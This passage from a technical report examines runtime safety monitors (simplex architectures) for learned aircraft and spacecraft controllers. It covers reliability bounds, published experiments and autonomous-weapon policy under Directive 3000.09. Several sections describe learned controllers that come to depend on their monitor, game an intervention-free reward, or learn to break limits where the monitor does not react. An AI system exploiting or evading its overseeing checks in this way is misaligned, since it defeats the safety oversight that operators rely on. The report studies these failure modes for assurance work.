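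Statistical guarantees for monitors have the same problem. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives an upper limit on the chance that a monitor misses a fault. One term in that limit is the total variation distance between the assumed distribution of faults and the distribution in flight, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If that distance is even 0.001, the guarantee cannot be better than 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too weak even for the controller that calls on the monitor every hundred hours.

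### Estimating the demand rate

A programme that wants credit for a low demand rate has to show that the rate is low. The easiest way is to run the controller and monitor together in simulation and count the interventions, but the count is only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a controller learns in perfectly still simulated air to pass 20 m above the height at which the monitor would switch. The simulation records no demands. In real air, turbulence pushes the aircraft 30 m lower on one dive in ten, and the monitor has to act. At ten dives an hour, the demand rate d is 1 per hour. The programme expected the override to let it use a less credible simulator, but it needs a credible one to show that the override is reliable enough.

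Flight tests are a better source, and they are affordable for this purpose. By the rule of three, 300 flight hours without a demand give 95% confidence that d is below 0.01. Testers would have to repeat those hours after any retraining that might change how the controller flies. The test flights also have to resemble the mission, because an opponent who forces the aircraft low will cause demands that would not occur on a quiet test range.

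A programme that is 95% confident in its limit for d and 95% confident in its limit for q can be only 90% confident in their product, because the two 5% doubts add. To be 95% confident overall, it could aim for 97.5% on each, which takes about 370 hours and 37,000 demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo apply the same reasoning to a pair of safety systems in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, where their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

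### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to avoid measuring q for every controller. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors assumed it contained faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

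When both systems are fallible, multiplying their failure probabilities is a mistake. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking a different question about the simple system, which they call B. They do not ask how often it fails, but how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Suppose that the complex system, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A, and that B is imperfect with probability p_B. Then

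$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le p_A\,p_B$$

The argument makes these assumptions:

- Engineers have identified the right safety properties, so that breaking one of them is the same thing as a dangerous failure.
- If B is perfect, it never fails, however long it operates.
- If B is imperfect, it fails every time A does. This is deliberately pessimistic.
- Learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail on a given demand, once p_A is known.

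The systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, and the last assumption justifies multiplying those two probabilities.

Assessors do not know p_A or p_B exactly, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include a probability C that such a common fault exists, and assume that both systems always fail if it does. With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the chance of failure on a demand is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, which improving either system would not reduce.

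For a monitor that watches a working controller, which is closer to runtime assurance, the corresponding bound is a rate:

$$\text{missed failures per hour} \le M_1 + F_A P_1$$

F_A is the rate at which the controller violates a safety property, P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these violations, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. F_A corresponds to d, and P₁ replaces q. Unlike q, P₁ does not depend on which demands arise, because the bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses all of them. A controller whose violations occur mostly where the monitor is weak therefore cannot increase P₁.

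Even with this bound, the demand rate must be low. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified system. Even at 1 in 10,000, and with M₁ at zero, the controller could break a safety property at most once in a hundred hours for the aircraft to meet the target of one hazard per million hours. The table of test demands gave the same limit.

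Applying the bound to a learned controller raises further difficulties. The bound covers only detection, since Littlewood and Rushby left recovery to future work, and a pull-up depends on physical conditions that vary between dives. The monitor must also be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. Bloomfield and Rushby (*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, 2025) recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes with external guards, but accept that a guard that has to perceive its surroundings may itself need machine learning. It would be hard to argue that such a guard is perfect.

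Training can also break the assumption that the controller's failures are independent of whether the monitor is imperfect. If engineers train the controller with the monitor running and penalise it for each intervention, it may learn to break safety limits where the monitor does not react. The controller would then fail more often if the monitor is imperfect. Terrosi and colleagues suggest a related experiment to test whether using the monitor's alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

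### Needless activations

A monitor can also act when there is no danger. Littlewood and Rushby include this in the total risk of a monitored system:

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1\,(M_1+F_A P_1) + c_2\,(M_2+F_B P_2)$$

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed failure and c₂ the cost of a needless activation. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that causes needless activations, F_B is how often they would then occur, and M₂ is the rate at which shared parts such as sensors cause needless activations. A reliable controller makes F_A small, which reduces the left-hand part of the sum but not the rest. For missed failures, Littlewood and Rushby regard a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 as a useful improvement. Where a needless activation would be serious, they suggest P₂ may have to be 1 in a million, unless tests show F_B is small too.

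American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997, is an example of a harmful activation. The designers of an onboard monitor had assumed that no real roll rate would exceed 40 degrees a second, so when the sensors correctly reported a higher one, the monitor treated it as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover the aircraft. The monitor had worked as specified, but the designers' assumption was wrong. A learned controller that flies in unexpected ways would probably set off checks of this kind.

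Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was checking for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

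The hazard formula needs a separate term for needless activations, equal to the number per hour multiplied by the chance that one causes an accident. Suppose a fighter in close formation makes a needless pull-up once every ten hours, and 1 in 100,000 of these ends in a collision with a wingman. That alone uses up the target of one hazard per million hours. Training affects this term too. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor did not respond to them with a riskier emergency action.

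### When the demand rate stops mattering

The simulator's effect on the demand rate has no bearing on safety if engineers have proved that the system stays safe for every possible command, as in the safety proof for the simplex architecture, and the proof's assumptions hold. In that case q is zero for the hazards the proof covers, so the product of d and q is zero for any d. A controller that reaches the edge of its safety envelope a thousand times an hour is no more likely to cause one of those hazards than a controller that never does, although it will perform its task much less well. Hazards outside the proof remain in u, and harm from the recoveries themselves still counts unless the proof covers that too.

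In practice, engineers can never be certain that the proof's assumptions hold. A controller that rarely approaches the edge of the safe region seldom tests those assumptions, so a low demand rate, d, protects against mistakes in the proof. The demand rate therefore matters more when the assumptions are less certain, and an official with strong evidence for them can reasonably worry less about the training simulator.

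Some overrides have no such proof. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a common design in which the monitor predicts where the untrusted controller will take the aircraft over a fixed period and switches to the backup if the prediction includes a forbidden state. By then it may be too late to recover. In the altitude example, a monitor that looked two seconds ahead would first predict a breach of the 150 m floor at 350 m, but the backup needs to start at 450 m. Every such dive would end below the floor, so the risk would depend heavily on the number of dives.

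Switching to the backup while it can still recover is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that this sometimes takes control away from the untrusted controller when it would have done no harm. They use reinforcement learning to find a less intrusive switching rule, which left the untrusted controller in control for longer in most of their simulated scenarios. An aircraft that relied on such a rule would again depend on a training simulator for its safety, because the monitor would have learned when to switch in one.

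## Experiments with learned controllers under a safety monitor

If training in a poor simulator makes a controller trigger its monitor more often, experiments should be able to measure the increase. Researchers have run learned controllers under monitors on simulated satellites, small robots and simulated cars. In most of these tests the monitor prevented the accident it was designed to prevent, though it often reduced performance on the task. But some of the controllers worked well only while a monitor was correcting them.

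### Satellites in a drone cage

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) summarises a three-year project at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The team used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that fly one satellite around another and inspect it. They placed a filter based on control barrier functions between the network and the thrusters. Tests in orbit are expensive, so the team flew quadrotor drones in a cage along scaled-down satellite paths.

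*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes these flights. The training simulator used simplified equations of orbital motion, enforced none of the safety limits, and let the network choose a new thrust every ten seconds. In the cage, the network and the filter ran 25 to 50 times as often. The team trained 20 networks, selected four, and flew them without further training. In six runs, the controller and the filter received simulated positions, and the drone only followed the resulting path. The team then repeated three of the runs using the drone's measured position instead.

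Dunlap and colleagues ran one network on simulated positions with and without the filter. Without it, the network inspected almost all of the 99 points on the other satellite. When the filter was on, it intervened often to enforce speed limits, and the network flew a slightly tighter orbit and missed some points but used less fuel. The paper does not count the interventions, and each arrangement was flown only once.

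For the collision test, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the other satellite. The filter had to keep the satellites' centres at least 10 m apart, the sum of their radii. When it used simulated positions, it kept the simulated satellite outside this limit, but the drone strayed inside because the filter had no information about the drone's position. When the team supplied the measured position, the simulated and measured positions both crossed the limit and then settled close to it. The filter prevented a headlong collision but did not maintain the guaranteed separation. The team suggests a robust filter, which would allow for disturbances.

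In the more favourable project summary, Hobbs and colleagues say the controller stayed on task in the cage "while adhering to safety constraints". That may be true of the learned controller, but it is not true of the collision test. When the learned controller used measured positions, noise made its thrust commands jitter, and its path drifted toward the cage wall with and without the satellite filter. A separate override, built on a model of the drone's motion, kept the drone off the wall. The satellite filter could not have done this because it was not designed to avoid walls.

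The project also timed the software on processors suitable for spacecraft. The networks and most versions of the filter finished each cycle in under 2 milliseconds. The filter took less time when the network's commands were already safe, so a badly trained network increases computing time as well as reducing performance.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put two simulator-trained networks on real machines. They ran each network in a separate computer partition from the monitor and backup, so that a fault or cyber-attack on the network's side could not spread to them. This separation addresses the proof's assumption that the learned controller acts only through the command it proposes.

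The first machine was a pendulum that a motor balanced upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The monitor computed an index from the angles and speeds, with 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of an estimated safety envelope. It switched to the backup controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network at 0.1, a gap that prevented rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control, and the backup restored the balance.

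To save computing time, the researchers had the monitor check only the current state, although the safety proof requires it to check the state that a command would lead to. They relied on the estimated envelope being much smaller than the true one. To test this, they varied the model's parameters by 5%, sampled states on the envelope's edge, and found none from which the backup failed. The test did not cover errors as large as the 25% overstatement in the altitude example.

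The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor using lidar. Its network had learned the task in simulated corridors and needed no adjustment on the real rover. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and ordered a stop if it got closer still. The researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor. In an ordinary run the monitor never stopped the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

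Another test, which Nesti and colleagues presented as a cyber-attack, resembled a reality gap. They doubled every speed the network commanded, which is roughly what would happen if a simulator had understated the motors' power by half. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor slowed the rover several times, and the rover reached the end without a collision or an emergency stop.

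This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the monitor's protection was incomplete. The researchers had kept the stopping distances at the sides short because longer ones would have constantly halted the rover in a corridor two metres wide. They considered these distances adequate because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The safety argument therefore relied on the learned controller's speed limit, which no longer held when the speed was doubled. Nesti and colleagues report no rates of violation or intervention for either machine.

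### Cars that miss an obstacle

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison between a guarded and an unguarded controller. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a simple lidar detector to find obstacles that a car's neural network has missed, and stops the car when it finds one. The detector has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for harmless objects beside the road. In the new design, the monitor uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

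The researchers tested both designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each arrangement ten times. To imitate a network that had missed an obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a nearby lane |
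|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the nearby lane, so the older monitor kept nine cars from finishing that test without preventing any accidents. The new monitor let most of them finish, in about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the unguarded car. In a separate simulation, the monitor gave the planning software the obstacle's location and let it choose a new route. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

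The new design gives up some independence in return. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor may use a learned function without losing its guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that function is independent of obstacle detection. They also work out what happens when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone causes an accident, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. The probability of an accident is then

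$$f_1\ \text{(Perception Simplex)},\qquad f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3\ \text{(Synergistic Simplex)},\qquad f_1+f_2-f_1f_2\ \text{(no monitor)}.$$

For example, with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92. The difference between the two monitors matters if a poor simulator tends to damage both functions together. In the CARLA tests, one end-to-end network both estimated the lane and detected obstacles. Bansal and colleagues treat the two outputs as independent, but unrealistic training images could easily make both worse.

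These tests also assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors. Because the researchers injected the fault, every run with an obstacle in the lane placed exactly one demand on the monitor. The results therefore show how a monitor responds to a blind controller, but not how often bad training would produce one. The satellite and rover tests have the same limitation, since their most dangerous commands came from a deliberately bad controller or from outside interference.

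### How dependence develops

In all these experiments, the monitor was added after training. Engineers can also train a controller with the monitor running. This keeps a real machine safe during training and avoids many pointless crashes in simulation, but it also changes what the controller learns.

Let σ(s, ℓ) be the command that gets past the monitor when the controller proposes ℓ in state s. Training now maximises

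$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\bigl(R(s_t,\sigma(s_t,\ell_t))-c\,k_t\bigr)\right]$$

where k is 1 when the monitor rejects the command and 0 otherwise, and c is a penalty that the engineers choose. If c is zero, every command that the monitor rejects in a given state leads to the same next state and the same reward. A dive that is slightly too steep and one that is suicidal look equally good to the learning algorithm. Nothing in the reward pushes the controller back toward safe commands, and if the backup's manoeuvre happens to earn a good reward, the algorithm will reinforce the unsafe command that triggered it.

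Suppose that, in the altitude example, a controller earns 10 points by diving until the backup takes over and 9 by pulling up slightly earlier on its own. Without a penalty, it will learn to leave the pull-up to the backup. The recovery lasts 5.5 seconds, or 55 checks at ten per second. If the controller keeps commanding a descent throughout, a penalty of 0.02 for each rejected command lowers its score by 1.1 points to 8.9, and pulling up on its own becomes the better choice.

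Another method is to store the backup's command in the training data in place of the rejected one. The controller then learns from examples of safe behaviour, but has no examples of a bad command followed by a bad result. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) compared this method with penalties on a simulated inverted pendulum. They used two learning algorithms, trained each controller for a million steps, and tested it from 1,000 random starting states without corrections. The controllers trained on the backup's commands eventually proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

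### Testing 880 controllers with the monitor on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison, training 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, monitor and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a satellite in two or three dimensions. They tested every finished controller 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

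The table covers two-dimensional docking with a monitor that simulates the backup's recovery before accepting a command. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the current controller's own flights. The limits applied to speed and were lower closer to the target.

| Training method | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Interventions per flight, monitor on | Violations per flight, monitor off |
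|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Monitor, backup's commands stored | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

Controllers trained with a monitor and no penalty docked in 92% of flights while the monitor was on, and it intervened in roughly 28% of time steps. When the researchers switched it off, the success rate fell to 34%, and the controllers broke a limit in about 84% of steps. Hamilton and colleagues call this dependence and conclude that training with a monitor always risks causing it.

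The top row of the table complicates that conclusion. Controllers trained without a monitor also did much better with one, succeeding 73% of the time with it and 27% without it. Their training gave them no incentive to stay within the speed limits, because breaking a limit neither ended the flight nor reduced the reward. In all the training methods that left controllers needing a monitor, the reward did little to discourage violations. The pendulum results fit this explanation. Breaking the pendulum's limit ended the run, so the ordinary reward already favoured staying upright. Controllers trained by PPO with a monitor and no penalty balanced the pendulum for the full 200 steps with or without the monitor, and the monitor did not intervene.

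A penalty for interventions usually helped, but it failed in the case shown, possibly because it was too small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, so 108 of them subtracted about 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In the runs that penalised breaking the maximum speed limit, each violation subtracted at least 0.1. But the size of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the same penalty worked with a monitor that used a safety envelope computed in advance. The controllers in that case docked in 88% of flights with the monitor and 89% without it, and needed about one intervention per flight. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to later work.

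Chance also had a large effect. Controllers trained with identical settings but different random starting values often differed in whether they became dependent, so the researchers trained ten controllers with each group of settings. If a programme trained only one controller and found it independent, that result would be little evidence that the next one would be independent too.

The results also depend on the learning algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues found that when the training data stored the backup's commands, pendulum controllers trained by PPO failed after about 65 steps without the monitor. A second algorithm, soft actor-critic, learned the pendulum task well from the same kind of data. Phan and colleagues had earlier found that the method failed with both algorithms they tried. Soft actor-critic rarely managed to dock the satellite under any training method, so its docking results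 are little evidence of whether controllers come to depend on the monitor.

AFRL's satellite project adopted the main lesson, and the 2025 summary warns that controllers will come to depend on the monitor unless the reward reinforces safe behaviour, for example by penalising interventions. Other designers accept some dependence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and treats the override as a safety floor that the controller can exploit. When the researchers disabled the override and its penalty, the average wait became shorter on all three simulated systems and control became markedly worse on two. The result does not show which change mattered more, because the researchers made both at once.

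### Interventions are not always demands

An intervention counts as a demand only if a hazard would have followed without it. The docking experiments show that interventions can far outnumber demands. Hamilton and colleagues tested controllers that had been trained without a monitor but with a penalty for violations, using a control barrier function filter in two dimensions. Without the filter, these controllers broke a limit about once per flight, but the filter changed their commands about 135 times per flight because it begins to act well before the edge of the envelope. Counting those changes as demands would greatly overstate how much safety depended on the filter.

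A monitor can also take over most or all of the task. In three-dimensional docking, a filter that relied on simulated recoveries intervened at every step, and the controllers docked in 3% of flights with it, compared with 80% without it. In one variant of the pendulum in *Learning When to Act*, the override acted on 80.6% of steps, so the system behaved much like the conventional controller behind it. Engineers could report either system as safe, but its safety record would provide evidence about the backup and little about the learned controller.

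### Correcting a controller after training

Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to correct a controller's mistakes as well as prevent their consequences. While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A one-step simulation predicts the state each command would have produced, and the learning algorithm penalises the command if the backup could not recover from that state. In the pendulum experiment, the monitor returns control to the retrained network once a longer simulation predicts that it will not trigger another switch soon. Phan and colleagues also applied the design to a rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

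Retraining the network on situations the real machine has met could repair some of the damage from a poor simulator. The method still needs a model to judge commands the machine did not carry out, but that model only has to be accurate for one step at a time. The greater problem for a military programme is that retraining replaces the controller that testers evaluated. The safety proof would still hold, but the demand rate and the monitor's chance of failure could both change during a deployment. Hamilton and colleagues planned to include the method in their comparison but had not yet done so.

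### The monitor as part of the training simulator

A controller trained with a monitor learns how the two behave together, so the simulator has to represent both the monitor and the aircraft accurately. Suppose the simulated monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft levels out, while the real one keeps control until the aircraft has climbed to 600 m. The controller may have learned to dive, let the backup recover the aircraft, and attack again immediately. In the real aircraft, the monitor would keep control for much longer and return it in a position the controller had seldom encountered in training. The override would still keep the aircraft above the floor, but the controller might lose fights it had won in the simulator.

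The same applies to the monitor's delays, its switching height and the errors in its sensors, and to any later updates to the monitor. If engineers raise the switching height after flight tests, a controller that has learned to fly just above the old height will trigger the new monitor constantly. Engineers who treat the controller and the monitor as separate components could easily miss this, since the safety proof doesn't require them to retrain the controller.

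A controller trained without the monitor doesn't learn to depend on it, but training then doesn't show how the monitor will affect the task. The satellite network that missed inspection points had trained without any speed limits. In the docking study, penalising violations directly and adding the monitor afterwards gave some of the best results, but the same approach produced the fall from 80% to 3% when the monitor was badly matched to the task. A programme that trains without the monitor therefore still needs an accurate simulation of it, or flight tests, to find out how the controller and monitor perform together.

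### Varying the simulator with the monitor fixed

None of these experiments varied the quality of the training simulator while keeping the monitor the same, which would be the most direct test of whether an override makes a cruder simulator acceptable. The test with doubled rover speeds comes close, but it changed the machine after training and involved one network and one run. The drone flights compared simulated with measured positions, which also changed the test conditions rather than the training.

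A suitable study could use a small drone version of the altitude example. The researchers would build four training simulators that overstate the pull-up acceleration by 0, 10, 25 and 50%. They would train 20 controllers in each simulator, ten without the monitor and ten with the monitor and a penalty for interventions, for a total of 80. They would build the monitor once, from measured flights, and use none of the training simulators to set or check it. They would then test every controller from the same starting states, either on the same drone or in a reference simulation that shares no data with the other four.

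The researchers should fly each controller with the monitor on and with it off. In a cage, a second override could protect the drone while the monitor is off, as it did in the satellite project, provided the researchers recorded its interventions separately. They would report task success, interventions and violations for each simulator. They would also replay a sample of the interventions in the reference simulation without the monitor to see how many had prevented a hazard.

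If the argument for a cruder simulator is right, task success should fall as the simulator gets worse, but violations with the monitor on should stay level. If violations rise in proportion to demands on the monitor, the monitor is about equally reliable for every controller, and controllers trained in poor simulators need it more often. If violations rise faster than demands, those controllers are also producing demands that the monitor handles less well, which is the effect Terrosi and colleagues looked for in their driving simulator. The researchers could then repeat the flights with monitors that take their acceleration figure from each training simulator, to measure the harm added when the simulator and monitor share an error.

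The number of flights would limit what the study could prove. If each controller made 150 guarded flights and one flight in five produced a demand, each group of ten controllers would supply 300 demands. If the monitor handled all of them without failing, the researchers could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100, and somewhat less confident if demands from the same controller resemble one another. A sample of that size would be enough to reveal a large effect of simulator quality, but 1 in 100 is a hundred times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needed for the aircraft with one demand every hundred hours.

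## What a safety envelope leaves unassured in a military mission

The experiments with monitors counted crashes and violations of limits that engineers had set beforehand as distances, speeds or angles. A military aircraft can do great harm while staying within all of those limits. The argument for a cruder training simulator assumes that every important hazard is a set of states that a monitor can detect. For an armed aircraft, this assumption holds for only some of the claims that a programme has to support.

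### Limits, conduct and success

Those claims fall into three groups: physical limits, conduct and mission success. Physical limits require that the aircraft not hit the ground, leave its assigned airspace or come too close to another aircraft. They suit runtime assurance best because engineers can write each one as an inequality involving positions and speeds, which instruments can usually measure.

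Conduct concerns whom the aircraft attacks and in what circumstances. The controller must identify the target correctly. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, a legal test called proportionality. The attack must also obey the rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when forces may use weapons.

Some rules of engagement are as easy to check as a minimum height, such as a ban on firing north of a river. The identity of a target is harder. Let x be the state of the aircraft, let r = 1 when the controller commands a weapon release, and let y be the true identity of the target. The forbidden set is then

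$$D=\{(x,r,y): r=1 \text{ and } y\ne\text{enemy}\}$$

Even where this definition works, no instrument measures y. The monitor can only estimate it from radar returns, images and radio signals, whereas the safety proof assumes that the sensors report the true state. The definition fails for proportionality, because two attacks can match in every position, speed and weapon setting, yet only one may be lawful if the commanders expected different numbers of civilians nearby.

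Mission success, whether that means destroying the target, protecting the bomber or winning the fight, depends on the whole course of the mission and on what the enemy does. An aircraft could stay within every safety limit by circling over its own base until it runs low on fuel and then landing, but it would not have accomplished its mission. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. A safety envelope can help with the risks, but it provides no evidence that the system will achieve those outcomes.

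### A wrong target inside the envelope

Suppose a learned controller flies an armed drone on patrol against enemy fighters. The monitor keeps the drone above 150 m, inside the patrol area, and at least 500 m from every aircraft that broadcasts its position. In the training simulator, enemy aircraft always came from the east and friendly ones from the west, because the scenario writers had placed the bases on those sides. The controller learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their direction of approach, which always worked in training.

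On a real patrol, a friendly fighter with a broken transmitter flies home from the east. The drone turns toward it at 6,000 m, well inside the patrol area, and fires from 8 km away. The monitor checks height, position and separation before every command, but it never intervenes because the backup could still recover each time. The missile hits the fighter without breaching the separation limit, which applies only to the drone.

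The simulator's aerodynamics may have been flawless, but its scenarios were wrong, and an override built around the aircraft's motion cannot detect that. In the hazard formula H = dq + u, the attack counts toward u, the rate of hazards that the monitor does not cover, which even a perfect override would not reduce. If the drone meets a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter once every 100 hours, one in five of these comes from the east, and the controller attacks all of those, then u is 0.002 per hour. That is one attack on a friendly aircraft every 500 hours, or 2,000 times the illustrative target of one hazard per million hours.

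A monitor that checks something other than the state of the aircraft might do better. Cofer lists several options, including the network's inputs, its internal activity and the consistency of its outputs. An input check looks for cases unlike the training data. It would probably pass this one because the training data contained many fighters approaching from the east. A second classifier, using shape in an infrared image, might identify the approaching aircraft differently from the controller and block the shot. But it would have to recognise aircraft about as well as the controller does, and it might be no easier to verify.

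Official reviews could miss the error too. Kapusta and colleagues warn about separate reviews that each approve a system within their own field. In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not realise that manipulated sensor data could make it move dangerously. Airworthiness officials could likewise correctly approve the drone's flight limits, and weapons engineers its missile release, while nobody examined how it chose targets. That choice may not take place on board. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lethal decision lies in the software that commands a drone, not in the drone itself. A monitor that checks only the drone's flight would not catch a mistake in that software.

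### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on such attacks is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

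The 2023 edition covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Its term for the drone's mistake is an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Whether an attack fits this definition depends on what people intended, which the aircraft's sensors cannot measure.

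Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures;
- complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

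Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the directive previously said "ensure", a stricter requirement. The rule about time and area already resembles a simplex architecture, with limits that a monitor can check and a fallback when the weapon cannot keep to them. The rules about adversaries and failures are much broader, and the directive defines failure to include the effects of decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations.

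The directive also sets out what senior officials must check in their two reviews of most new autonomous weapons. Before formal development, they must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive sets no maximum rate for such engagements. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

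The patrolling drone's programme could not meet these requirements with evidence about its monitor alone. It would have to show how often the controller mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, including when a transmitter has failed. It might also need new approval after retraining the controller. The safety proof covers any controller, but the directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

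### When the safe state is not safe

An override needs somewhere safe to take the aircraft. On a test range, it can make the aircraft climb with its wings level, circle, or fly home. In combat, any of these may expose the aircraft to enemy fire or leave the people it was protecting undefended.

In the altitude example, the recovery takes 5.5 seconds and ends at 150 m. If the backup then climbs at 50 m/s and keeps control until it reaches 600 m, the aircraft follows a predictable path for 14.5 seconds in total. A missile travelling at 900 m/s covers 13 km in that time. The safety proof still holds if the missile hits, because the forbidden states included only heights below the floor.

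The recovery is still the right choice when the aircraft would otherwise certainly crash, but a needless intervention exposes the aircraft to enemy fire for no benefit. Suppose that 1 intervention in 20 prevents a crash, and that the enemy shoots down 1 aircraft in 10 during recoveries but none that keep manoeuvring freely. Over 1,000 interventions, the force would lose 50 aircraft without the override and 100 with it. Engineers who distrust their model of the aircraft usually widen the safety margin, which makes needless interventions more common. A margin that is sensible in peacetime could therefore increase aircraft losses in war. An enemy who learns what triggers the override may also try to set it off.

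Engineers could add every state within range of a known enemy missile launcher to the forbidden states, so that the backup must avoid those too. They would then need a model of the enemy's weapons, which is likely to be less certain than a model of their own aircraft, and launchers move. If the launchers' ranges cover the whole target area, every state inside it is forbidden, and the monitor will never let the aircraft in.

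Holding fire is not always safe either. It protects friendly aircraft from the drone, but a drone that holds fire while defending a ship may let a missile through. The directive allows for this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as never engaging targets. Kapusta and colleagues adapt the definitions in *MIL-STD-882E* so that harm includes damage to mission outcomes, which means a needless retreat that ruins the mission counts as a mishap.

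### Geofences, interlocks, authorization and narrower missions

A programme can respond by restricting what the controller can do. Some restrictions make a claim about the controller's conduct part of the safety envelope, so that a monitor can enforce it, while others only make a mistake less likely.

| Safeguard | What a monitor can enforce | What stays outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | The aircraft stays inside a set area | Who else is in the area |
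| Weapon interlock | No release unless position, height, time and arming are correct | Whether the target is an enemy |
| Human authorization | No release without an operator's approval | Whether the operator was right |
| Narrower mission | Any condition that now depends only on measurements | Whatever judgement the mission still requires |

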